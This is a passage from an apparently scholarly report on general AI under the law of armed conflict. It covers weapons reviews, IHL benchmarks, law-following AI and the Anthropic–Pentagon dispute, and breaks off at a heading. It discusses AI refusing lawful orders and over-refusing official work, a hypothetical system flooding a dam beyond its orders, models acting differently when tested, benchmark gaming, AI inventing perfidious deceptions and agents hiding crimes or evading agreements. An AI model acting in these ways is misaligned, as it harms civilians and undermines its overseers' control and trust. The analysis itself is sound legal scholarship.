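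Saito and colleagues argue that the third hacker fails the "one causal step" test because the system, rather than the hacker, makes many decisions between the launch and the harm. Delay alone would not matter. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who lays a mine participates directly in hostilities even if it explodes much later, because that person has already decided what will set it off.

On their reading, the launch is also not an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation. The guidance gives a drone strike as an example of such an operation, in which the people who fly the drone, mark the target, pass on orders and command the team all participate directly. The third hacker has no human partners, and no detailed plan exists at launch. Like financing, scientific research and weapons production, the launch therefore builds up a party's capacity to fight but counts only as indirect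 participation, so the hacker keeps a civilian's protection from attack.

The answer depends on how much the hacker decides before launch, which Saito and colleagues divide into five levels. The table applies these levels to a civilian in A who wants to disrupt B's ammunition trains, assuming the tests for harm and belligerent nexus are met.

| Level | What the person fixes | Example of an instruction | Direct participation? |
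|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Run this exploit on this signalling computer at 2 a.m. | Yes |
| 2 | Target and type of method | Break into this signalling computer through its remote login | Yes |
| 3 | Target | Disable this signalling computer | Contested |
| 4 | Scope or class of targets | Stop military trains leaving this depot | Contested |
| 5 | Goal | Reduce the ammunition reaching the front | No, on Saito and colleagues' reading |

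They place their third hacker at level 5. But that hacker has already chosen which organisation to attack, so the case might belong at level 4, where they consider the existing concepts strained but usable. The gap may be smaller than it appears. They also report no documented case of civilian hackers using such a system in the Russia–Ukraine war, but the technical barrier is low. They cite Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its model Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

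If Saito and colleagues are right, a hacker can stay protected by giving vaguer orders and letting the machine work out whom to hurt. One objection is that a computer worm also spreads by itself without breaking the causal link to its author. Saito and colleagues reply that a worm carries out decisions its author encoded, whereas the multi-agent system generates its own. This reply gives the system's outputs the same legal effect as another person's choices. If a general AI is an object, it makes more sense to treat everything between the launch and the harm as one step, because no other person decides anything. Israel's Supreme Court has held that ordering others to participate is itself direct participation, and the same should hold when the orders go to software.

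That reading needs a time limit, because direct participation exposes people to lethal attack without trial. Saito and colleagues think that "for such time as" has nothing to apply to once the hacker walks away, but it could still cover the time the hacker spends preparing, launching and supervising the system. B would rarely find the hacker that quickly, but it could prosecute later, since protection from attack is not immunity from criminal law.

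### Engineers who build or run military models

Whether B may target a civilian engineer depends mainly on how close the engineer's work comes to a particular operation. An engineer who trains a general model that A's army later buys is building military capacity, so B may not target that engineer, although anyone who works inside a military objective could be killed in a lawful attack on it. An engineer is much more like a member of the drone team if they load the map of B's bridges and set the system's goals for Friday's strike, or if they watch the system during the strike and correct it.

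Vague goals are less likely to protect these engineers than to protect the lone hacker. The engineers work with soldiers on an operation that others have planned, so their contribution can be integral to that operation even if the AI chooses the details.

Maintenance is harder to classify. Boothby counts loading defensive equipment onto attack aircraft as direct participation. On his approach, a contractor who repairs the model overnight so that it can resume selecting targets may lose protection. Under the ICRC's guidance, the repair would count as direct participation only if it were part of a specific operation. An engineer who sends the same security update to every customer, including the clinic and the army, should remain protected on either view, because the update is not meant to help one side fight.

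Saito and colleagues suggest that AI platforms record how specific each user's instructions were. Such records could help show what a contractor decided, but a hacker who runs a model on a personal computer would leave none.

Engineers who serve in the armed forces are combatants whatever they work on. Civilian contractors authorised to accompany the forces become prisoners of war if captured, but they lack a combatant's immunity if they have taken part in the fighting.

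### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is a standard example. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they do not abuse legal protection.

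In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defenders' AI classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system holds its fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which cause human casualties even though no person on the defending side has misread anything.

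The treaty refers to "confidence" and to leading an adversary "to believe", but White and colleagues accept that a deceived AI system does not believe or trust. They propose reading these terms functionally, so that it is enough for the false signal to make the system hold back as the law requires. Otherwise, the army whose machines most reliably spared medical convoys would be the easiest to attack. Armies would then have a reason to make their systems ignore such signals, which would endanger real ambulances.

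A more cautious reading, which treats the defending force rather than its software as the adversary, reaches the same result. The force's commanders decided in advance to spare vehicles that transmit the recognised codes, and the attackers betrayed the trust behind that decision, so nobody has to decide whether an AI can trust anyone. This reading is weaker if a general AI concludes that a convoy is medical from evidence its commanders never considered.

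An attacker could exploit that weakness by sending apparently random noise that the other side's AI has learned to associate with ambulances. White and colleagues would focus on whether the attacker deliberately induced the mistake and exploited it, but they concede that the line between perfidy and lawful electronic warfare is unclear. The rule against perfidy also requires someone to be killed, injured or captured, so it doesn't cover a false convoy that destroys only unmanned launchers. A separate rule forbids misuse of the red cross and other recognised signals even without casualties, but it would probably not cover noise that no treaty recognises, a gap that will matter more if machines replace soldiers at the front.

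A general AI might also invent the deception. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) reports a warning from Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that autonomous cyber-defence agents could learn to imitate protected symbols, such as the Red Cross emblem, to make attackers stop. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) describes perfidy as requiring "a mental state capable of consciousness and intentionality". White and colleagues look for that intent in the people who design or direct the system. If A's officers neither planned nor foresaw the trick, it may not be perfidy, and White and colleagues leave open whether recklessness should be enough. A would have a much weaker defence if its officers had seen the system fake a medical signal once and then redeployed it unchanged.

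## Can a general AI system be legally reviewed before it is used?

Before state A lets its general AI plan an attack on state B's bridge, A has to carry out a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review for every new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The review works fairly well for a missile, which does one job and stays the same until engineers rebuild it. A general AI is harder to review because it does many jobs and its behaviour can change overnight.

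### How a weapons review works

Article 36 binds only the 174 states that have joined the Protocol. Lubin notes in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) that the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined, and that lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty. The United States still reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy.

The duty to review a weapon under Article 36 begins when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) describes the British practice. The defence ministry holds its first formal review when it decides to commit money to a new capability. It may also have to review a weapon that a company develops with government funding. Companies have no duty under Article 36, so if one builds a strike drone with its investors' money, nobody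 has to review it until the ministry wants to buy it.

*Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on IHL and the development of targeting AI, divides the review into two parts. The lawyer first asks whether the weapon is unlawful by nature, which it is if it causes unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a military objective, or has effects that the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Some treaties also ban particular weapons outright, such as blinding lasers. If the weapon passes, the lawyer asks in which circumstances its use would be lawful. For example, a very large bomb might pass on the condition that it is not dropped on a town.

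The review has to assume some normal use, because a soldier can commit a crime with almost any weapon. A rifle is not unlawful merely because someone could shoot a prisoner with it. The state therefore sets out how it intends and expects its forces to use the weapon, and gathers evidence of how it performs when used that way. For a missile, this might include how often it hits its target, how far its fragments fly and what happens when it loses its guidance signal. Engineers can measure all of this on a test range, and the results also apply to other missiles of the same design.

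A state that finds a weapon unlawful may still keep it. Sari and Evans explain that Article 36 concerns only use and leaves development and possession to other treaties. States have no agreed method for reviews, and Lubin reports that only a handful publicly acknowledge conducting them.

### Where general AI strains the review

Afina doubts that Article 36 covers all the AI that armies use for targeting. The ICRC generally describes means of warfare as physical, which seems to exclude software, and a program is not a method of warfare. On this reading, a program that only recommends targets would not need review, even if an attack follows directly from its output. States once had a similar problem with fire, which also has peaceful uses such as cooking. They agreed on a protocol that covers munitions designed to set fire to objects or burn people. A test based on design purpose works poorly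 for general AI, which has no fixed task.

If A reviews its system anyway, it has to describe the system's normal use. Task Force Lima, which the United States set up in 2023 to look for military applications of generative AI, found more than 180, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). A lawyer can review one such application, such as ranking bridges by military traffic, but nobody can review a use defined as "whatever the commander asks for". A could approve particular uses instead of the whole model, perhaps allowing the system to estimate repair times but not to choose targets. This would give up much of general AI's appeal, and a commander in a hurry could go beyond the approved uses just by typing a different question.

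An approval can also go out of date. Afina is most concerned about systems that keep learning after deployment, but a language model that learns nothing in the field can still change. Its supplier may release a new version, or A's staff may rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to another database. Engineers also compress models, storing their numbers less precisely, so that armies can run them on a drone or a laptop near the front. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing models to four bits per number severely damaged their performance on military decisions, so a review of the full-size model would be poor evidence about the compressed copy.

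Many military models begin as commercial ones. The American company Scale AI made Defense Llama by further training Meta's openly available Llama model on material that included military doctrine and IHL. ChatBIT, a Chinese military model for open-source intelligence, also builds on Llama. In both cases Meta had already shaped much of the model's behaviour before anyone adapted it for military use. Afina adds that an army that relies on open-source code may never be able to trace everyone who contributed to it. A's reviewer could test what the finished system does, but could not reconstruct how its original training influenced its judgements about excessive harm.

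Testing may also affect the result because a language model, unlike a missile, may detect that it is being tested. During safety tests, models' output has sometimes included remarks that the situation looks artificial. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, A's review will measure only its best behaviour. A model that treats the scenario as a game might instead behave worse, bombing a hospital that it would spare in a real war. A could reduce both errors by running the system alongside real planning without acting on its output, as Hackett and Comninos suggest for detention. But A can do this with real attacks only if it is already at war, and the review is supposed to come first.

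### Tests of language models' compliance with IHL

Researchers have begun to publish benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that cover the law of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested three commercial models in simulated air crises. In each run, one model played six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

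| Model | Civilian targets attacked per run | Runs with at least one such attack | Dual-use targets attacked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

In each run, six countries took three actions per turn over 14 turns, making 252 choices, and even Llama attacked civilian targets in fewer than 2% of them. That is still far too many when the target may be a refugee camp. Llama was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to attack a civilian target at least once, but the data do not clearly show a difference between the other two, so the ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets.

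Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three past attacks. A bridge on a supply route was assigned 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the figure for each target never changed, the models must have shifted towards targets with higher expected deaths as the crisis went on. A test with only one decision per model would not have shown this shift.

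The design limits what a reviewer can conclude. Drinkall accepts that offering a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same crises, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better. The dual-use attacks were not necessarily unlawful, since A's planned strike on the bridge would count as one. Drinkall offers the results as a way to compare models, not as a prediction of what a model adapted for military use would do in a real conflict.

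Later tests have included newer models. In March 2026, Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with identifying names removed. Experts in military law annotated each scenario, and many contained a legal trap, such as human shields or a military target next to a protected building. The researchers separately measured how often each model mentioned the legal limits that applied and how often its recommendations respected them. Recommendations from the leading commercial models generally complied with the law. Those from small models meant for use near the front did far worse, with violation rates approaching 70%. Models recommended illegal actions less often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Removing information from the scenarios made their decisions much worse.

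*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested legal knowledge instead. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One question concerns an attack on a valuable target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some other questions, including one about a senior officer's financial disclosure, have nothing to do with attacks. A model that knows the rules can evidently still break them, since GPT-4o shared the top score but attacked a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's runs.

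### How far a reviewer could rely on these tests

A bad result would be more useful to A's reviewer than a good one. If the system recommends bombing hospitals in a simulation, A has good reason to reject it or at least to find out why. A good score may not show how this version of the model will behave with A's instructions, data and officers, which the reviewer needs to know. All three benchmarks also predate the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

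There is no agreed pass mark, and a low error rate can be misleading. Afina gives the example of Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that searched for militants' couriers. Leaked documents reported a false alarm rate of 0.18% when the program was allowed to miss half of the real couriers. At that rate, scanning a million people who were not couriers would produce 1,800 false alarms. The program also wrongly flagged an Al Jazeera journalist because of the nature of his work. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many people the system will assess and what happens to those it flags.

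Another weakness of published benchmarks is that developers can train a model to do well on them. *The LLM Mirage* makes the general point that people game a measure once it becomes a target, and proposes live benchmarks tied to IHL. Gaming would do less damage if A used public benchmarks only to reject bad systems early. A could then run secret tests of the exact system it plans to use, with the officers who will use it, and compare their decisions with those of officers working without AI. This review would be expensive, but armies already spend heavily on testing missiles.

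### Reviews during development

Afina would have states repeat legal reviews, starting during development and continuing after deployment. The reviews would cover decision-support tools even if Article 36 does not. Commanders must take precautions before an attack, which they can hardly do with a system whose reliability nobody has checked. States must also respect IHL and ensure that others respect it, which in Afina's view requires them to examine any system that could lead to violations.

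A fixed timetable for reviews would not suit every system, since some change daily and others never do. Afina suggests software that constantly monitors a system and alerts users when the system's performance has changed enough to need another full review. This could work for target recognition, where A can later check whether the "ammunition truck" was a bus. It would work less well for proportionality, because there is no agreed measure for the software to check against.

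Sari and Evans want governments to tell companies much earlier what the law requires. If A's lawyers find a serious fault in a finished system, A must pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect this would create pressure to bend the law instead. They criticise Britain's main guidance on military AI for giving almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and only three to law. The guidance tells developers to obtain their own legal advice, but most British AI companies are small and many employ no lawyers. In any case, a company's lawyer cannot decide how Britain interprets Britain's legal obligations.

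They therefore want the defence ministry to settle its own interpretation and turn it into performance requirements for particular uses. The lawyers who conduct Britain's weapons reviews could then advise companies, including start-ups, before a formal review begins. These lawyers currently have no mandate to give companies such advice, and they are already stretched.

This would probably work best with companies that build mainly for armies. A company that trains a general AI for hundreds of millions of civilians may not redesign it for one defence ministry. The ministry would have more influence over the contractor that later adapts the model, writes its instructions and connects it to weapons. It makes sense to impose legal requirements on those steps because they could determine whether the system only advises A's commander or launches the drones itself.

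### A law of peacetime military preparation

Lubin thinks international law pays too little attention to what happens before a war, and wants it to include what philosophers call *jus ante bellum*, or justice in military preparation. To show why, Lubin imagines Emberstrike, a fleet of AI-powered drones whose developers trained it mostly on fighting in open countryside. When an army sends the drones into a city, they flag people repairing rooftop antennas as threats. They raise so many alerts that the human operators cannot assess them properly and approve too many strikes. The operators make the final mistake, but the engineers' choice of training data years earlier made it likely.

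IHL already requires states in peacetime to review weapons, try to keep military sites away from civilians, and teach their forces the law. Lubin also reads the duty to take constant care to spare civilians as applying in peacetime, including to how intelligence agencies collect and check data. But Lubin considers all these duties too vague or limited to control the development of military software. States could write a new treaty on preparation, but Lubin expects that interpreting existing rules more broadly will often be more productive.

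The proposal does not yet give developers a rule they could follow. Lubin leaves open which preparations the law should cover and how anyone would monitor secret programmes. Emberstrike is also a weaker example than it seems, because a competent weapons review would check whether drones trained in the countryside can operate safely in a city. The proposal is more useful for preparation that a weapons review might not cover. If A's officers spend years of exercises approving everything an AI recommends, they may do the same in war, even if every weapon involved has passed its review.

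### The right to life

Human rights law also requires states to assess new weapons. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said that states must always consider how weapons affect the right to life, both when developing new weapons and when selling or using existing ones (quoted in Shany 2024, *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*). The Committee added that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they first establish that using them would comply with Article 6 and other international law.

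This duty could fill some of the gaps in Article 36. The United States, India, Iran and Israel have all joined the Covenant, and a state that sells a general AI targeting system would have to consider its effects even if it never used the system itself. But the Committee's statements do not bind states, and the United States and Israel reject its view that the Covenant also protects people outside a state's own territory. In wartime, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on IHL, so the Covenant would probably not change the answer for the bridge. The Covenant mainly helps by requiring the state to prove that the weapon is lawful before using it.

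Shany, a former member of the Committee, argues that the fair comparison is between a machine and a realistic human, with the usual errors and biases. If A accepted this, it would have to test its officers as well as its AI, a comparison that Drinkall's benchmark does not include.

### Whether existing reviews can adapt

A government could reply that it can do most of this without new law. Article 36 does not prescribe a method, so a state may review each use of a model separately, treat a major update as a new weapon and involve lawyers while engineers are still designing the system. Afina relies on duties that states already have, and Sari and Evans mainly ask the British government to explain and apply its existing obligations. Some delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have suggested that states share good practice on reviews, which would not require a new treaty.

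A's adapted approval might specify the model version, its standing instructions, the databases and weapons it can use, the tasks it may perform and the officers who must check its output. Any change to these would suspend the approval until A had tested the new arrangement. Urgent security fixes would need a faster procedure, because otherwise A would have to either run software with known flaws or break its own rules.

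The reply is convincing about how to review a general AI but much less convincing about enforcement. Better reviews in Britain do not oblige a state outside the Protocol to improve its own, and even a party to the Protocol does not have to publish its reviews or let anyone inspect them. State A could approve its general AI after a week of easy tests, and State B would probably never find out.

The reviewer may also have to reject open-ended orders such as "stop ammunition reaching the front by Friday" and approve only narrower tasks, because no set of tests can cover everything a general AI might do to carry out such an order. A's generals might dislike this limit, and A could try to widen the approval by training the system to refuse unlawful acts, but the reviewer would then have to test the refusals too.

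## Should a military AI system refuse unlawful orders?

If state A trains its general AI to refuse unlawful orders, it gives software a task that the law already gives to every soldier.

### The soldier's duty to disobey

Under customary international law, a soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to any reasonable person in the soldier's place, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses the same threshold, so a soldier charged with a war crime cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as a defense. The threshold is high because armies depend on obedience, and a gunner rarely sees the intelligence behind a target.

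Countries apply the duty to disobey unlawful orders differently. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* contrasts the United States with Germany. American soldiers may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, while in Germany an order must also respect human dignity and be "of use for service". A German soldier may therefore be free to refuse some orders that an American would have to obey.

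The duty to refuse unlawful orders also restrains commanders. An officer who wants to burn down a village needs drivers, gunners and radio operators, and any of them might refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Soldiers have often obeyed such orders anyway, but the officer cannot count on it. With a fleet of obedient drones, the officer would not need anyone else's cooperation.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls obedient systems of this kind "AI henchmen". Such a system is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. AI henchmen could be better accomplices than people, because they would have no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence and their users might be able to erase their memories. They could also hide a crime from the user, who could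 then plausibly deny knowing about it.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a US president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the rival candidate. The order goes through an AI adviser that can send commands directly down the chain of command, a feature meant to preserve presidential control in a crisis. Killing the candidate would be murder under US military law and an attack on a civilian under the law of war. The threat of prosecution might not deter the president, who would be immune under some readings of a 2024 Supreme Court decision. If the agents obey orders regardless of the law, the order may never reach a person who could refuse it.

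### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require law-following AI, meaning agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The agents they have in mind would match human experts at anything a person can do at a computer, which is close to general AI. Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. That could work for a speed limit but hardly for proportionality. Language models can read laws in ordinary language, and future agents could keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore train agents to obey the law in general instead of giving them a fixed list of commands.

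They care more about obedience to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law than to niche rules, and they are open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that may be illegal. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where AI replaces government officials, partly because officials and states often have immunity from lawsuits, which weakens the threat of punishment afterwards. There, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

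The agents would have duties but no rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not argue that they should be legal persons. But placing a duty directly on a machine conflicts with the view of many governments that IHL binds states and people, not machines. A's parliament could get most of the benefit by placing the duty on people, for example by forbidding commanders to deploy an agent that has not passed tests of whether it refuses unlawful orders. The AI would remain an object, and refusal would be a safety feature, like the catch on a rifle. The tests would still need a standard for judging conduct that is criminal only if someone intends it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that standard open, but for now they treat an agent's conduct as unlawful if a human who acted the same way would probably have broken the law.

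Grimal and Pollard think machines should refuse more than this. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which several independent systems would each check one aspect of an order. The robot would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality, and would also look for signs that its commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If it found such a human error, it would reject the order even if the order complied with IHL. Grimal and Pollard believe that the duty to take precautions will eventually require commanders to use these robots and respect their refusals. Their most extreme case is a robot that refuses to launch nuclear weapons.

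They compare refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's mistake. The comparison also shows the risk. As they acknowledge, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. Their continuous checks fit well with the existing duty to call off an attack when the facts change, but refusing lawful orders is harder to justify. An angry commander can still choose a lawful target, and anger alone does not make the attack unlawful. If A's system detects signs of revenge, alerting a second officer would be better than refusing the order, because a person would still make the decision.

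### An order to strike a doubtful convoy

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. one of A's officers orders the general AI, which controls four armed drones, to destroy nine trucks before they cross the bridge in twelve minutes. The trucks are heavily loaded and left a depot that B's army uses. But two have white roof panels that might be an aid organisation's markings, and an aid group told A yesterday that it would send flour along a nearby road. The system estimates a 70% chance that the trucks carry ammunition.

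This order is not manifestly unlawful, because the officer may have information that the system lacks. IHL does not require a specific percentage of certainty, but the duty to take precautions makes a 70% estimate hard to defend if a quick check could improve it.

The system could refuse. If A faced ten convoys like this one and the estimate was accurate, refusing every time would spare about three aid convoys and let about seven loads of ammunition through. Some of A's soldiers would probably die as a result. A refusal might only delay the strike, because the officer could still send a crewed aircraft unless A has replaced its pilots. After a few refusals, officers would demand a less cautious system or find a way around this one.

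Alternatively, the system could hold fire and ask for confirmation. It would show the officer the white panels and the aid group's message, fly one drone lower for a better look, and suggest telephoning the group. Suppose this takes four of the twelve minutes. If the group replies that its drivers have changed roads, the officer cancels the strike. If its trucks are still parked thirty kilometres away, the officer can confirm with much better evidence. But a tired officer may just press "confirm", so A could require the officer to enter a reason or a second officer to agree. If jamming prevents any reply, the system should let the trucks cross, since a missed strike breaks no rule of IHL.

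Finally, the system could obey and keep a record of the order, the images, its estimate and its warning. If the trucks carried flour, the record would not save the drivers. It would still help investigators establish what the officer knew, which matters for criminal responsibility, and an officer who expected an investigation might take more care. But A's army would control the record and could delete it, so a copy would be safer with a military prosecutor outside the officer's chain of command.

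Asking for confirmation is the best response here because the doubt is about facts that someone can check. If the officer replies that the trucks are carrying aid and orders the system to hit them anyway, it should refuse, even if the officer confirms the order again. Obeying and keeping a record makes more sense when the facts are clear and the disagreement is about judgement, for example whether destroying nine truckloads of shells justifies the expected deaths of two villagers. The system should keep watching even after the officer confirms. If the lead truck stops and people start unloading flour, A has to call off the strike.

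### Vague rules, legal disputes and enemy tricks

Much of IHL is less clear than the ban on shooting prisoners. If A's system refused every attack it considered excessive, it would impose one debatable standard on the whole army. A can avoid this by using the threshold it already applies to soldiers, so that the system refuses only obviously unlawful orders. The drawback is that commanders would still decide all the doubtful cases, so refusal would protect civilians better against massacres than against careless or overly permissive targeting.

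States also disagree about what the law is. For example, an attack on an oil terminal whose exports pay for B's war may be lawful under the American view but not under the majority view. The system would presumably have to follow A's interpretation, as A's soldiers do. A government could weaken the safeguard by adopting a permissive interpretation, but it would have to do so in advance, and an officer could not invent a new one on the spot.

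A more serious version of this objection is that a government can make terrible things legal. A reader of O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* (2022), an earlier online essay, pointed out that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed that the problem needs more analysis and said nobody is close to settling which country's law an agent should follow. In war, IHL partly answers this, since a state can't use its own legislation to excuse a breach of international law. A's system could treat the clearest rules of IHL as a minimum that no domestic law or order can lower. But a government bent on atrocities would probably remove that minimum from the system before giving the order.

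An enemy could also exploit the refusals. B might put white panels on every ammunition truck, or capture one of A's drones and test it to find out what makes it hold fire. Such tricks can fool human pilots too, but one that fools a drone may fool every other drone running the same model. Requests for confirmation limit the damage, because an officer with other intelligence can clear the drones to fire. B would still gain time, since fifty disguised convoys, at four minutes per request, would take up more than three hours of officers' attention. But refusals could also protect A if B broke into the command link and ordered A's drones to bomb A's own towns.

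### Developers' limits on military use

A private company that trains a military AI system may decide what a state's forces can do with it. This became a public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

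*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the negotiations failed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline. About an hour before it passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a designation the department can use to exclude suppliers from sensitive systems.

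Anthropic explained its two limits in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where their mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians, and it regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that the limits concerned only "high-level usage areas".

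The department saw the limits as a threat to its control of operations. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also stated that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

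The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them.

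In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block functions that the department considered authorised. It also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

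The two sides disagreed about whether a company may rule out uses that the law allows; neither was arguing for unlawful orders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic could reply that a manufacturer knows its product's faults and may say what the product is not fit for. Amodei made roughly this argument to the department in January, attributing the limits to the company's knowledge of how its models fail.

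Law-following AI would avoid part of this dispute, because it would refuse only what the law forbids. A military that wants AI for "all lawful uses" gives up nothing, in principle, if the AI refuses unlawful ones. In practice, though, the AI may misjudge what is lawful. At the appeal hearing, one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to any supplier's model, even if the supplier can't change it after delivery. Refusals designed for public users can also interfere with official work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

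A could deal with this by separating the roles. Its government would decide how to interpret the law, the company would train the system to follow that interpretation, and A's own testers would check that the system refuses unlawful orders and obeys lawful ones. The contract would forbid changes to the system after delivery. It would also include any further limits, such as a ban on uses for which the model is too unreliable, and A could buy from another company if it found them unacceptable.

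This arrangement keeps the company out of operations, but it lets a government remove any refusal it finds inconvenient. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to require proof before deployment would help if A's parliament made it law and someone outside the army ran the tests. People who expect their government to ignore such a law may prefer the company to keep some control, even though the company is unelected.

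### Agreements between states

A's refusals also matter to B, even in peacetime. States act only through their agents, so an agreement is worth little if the agents might not keep it. O'Keefe's 2022 essay illustrates this with two AI companies that consider sharing profits and adopting common safety measures instead of racing each other. One might build an agent to maximise the value of its shares. That agent could create another to earn money secretly and post cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would then bypass the company, and its partner could hardly claim any of it. A partner who foresaw this would probably reject the deal.

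A and B would have a similar problem if they agreed not to attack each other's railways. A's government might intend to comply, but its general AI, still under orders to keep ammunition from reaching the front, might find a deniable way to disable B's railway signals. B would have less reason to sign if it expected this.

O'Keefe suggests terms that would make such promises more credible. Both sides would use only law-following agents and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. They would resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would examine the agents and how the parties had developed them.

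Companies might accept these terms, but armies are much less likely to open their command systems to an inspector. Even if A did, the inspector could not rule out that A had another copy with the refusals removed. Law-following agents would therefore help most with agreements that B can partly check for itself. For example, B would notice if its trains stopped running, and A's law-following agents would be less likely to stop them against the wishes of A's government.

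## Who answers when a general AI system breaks the law of war?

Training A's system to refuse unlawful orders does not help if the system breaks the law without being ordered to. Suppose A's officers tell it to stop ammunition reaching the front by Friday, and give it network access so that it can disable B's railway signals. The signals are well defended, so on Thursday night the system breaks into the controls of a dam instead and opens the gates, which nobody in A's army ordered or even thought of. The flood washes away the road to the bridge and drowns thirty villagers.

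An officer who had done the same thing by hand would almost certainly have broken IHL, which tightly restricts attacks that release floodwater on civilians. It is less obvious who answers for the system. State B could claim reparation from State A. A court could try an individual for a war crime, or a commander for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. General AI creates a different problem for each of these routes.

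### State responsibility

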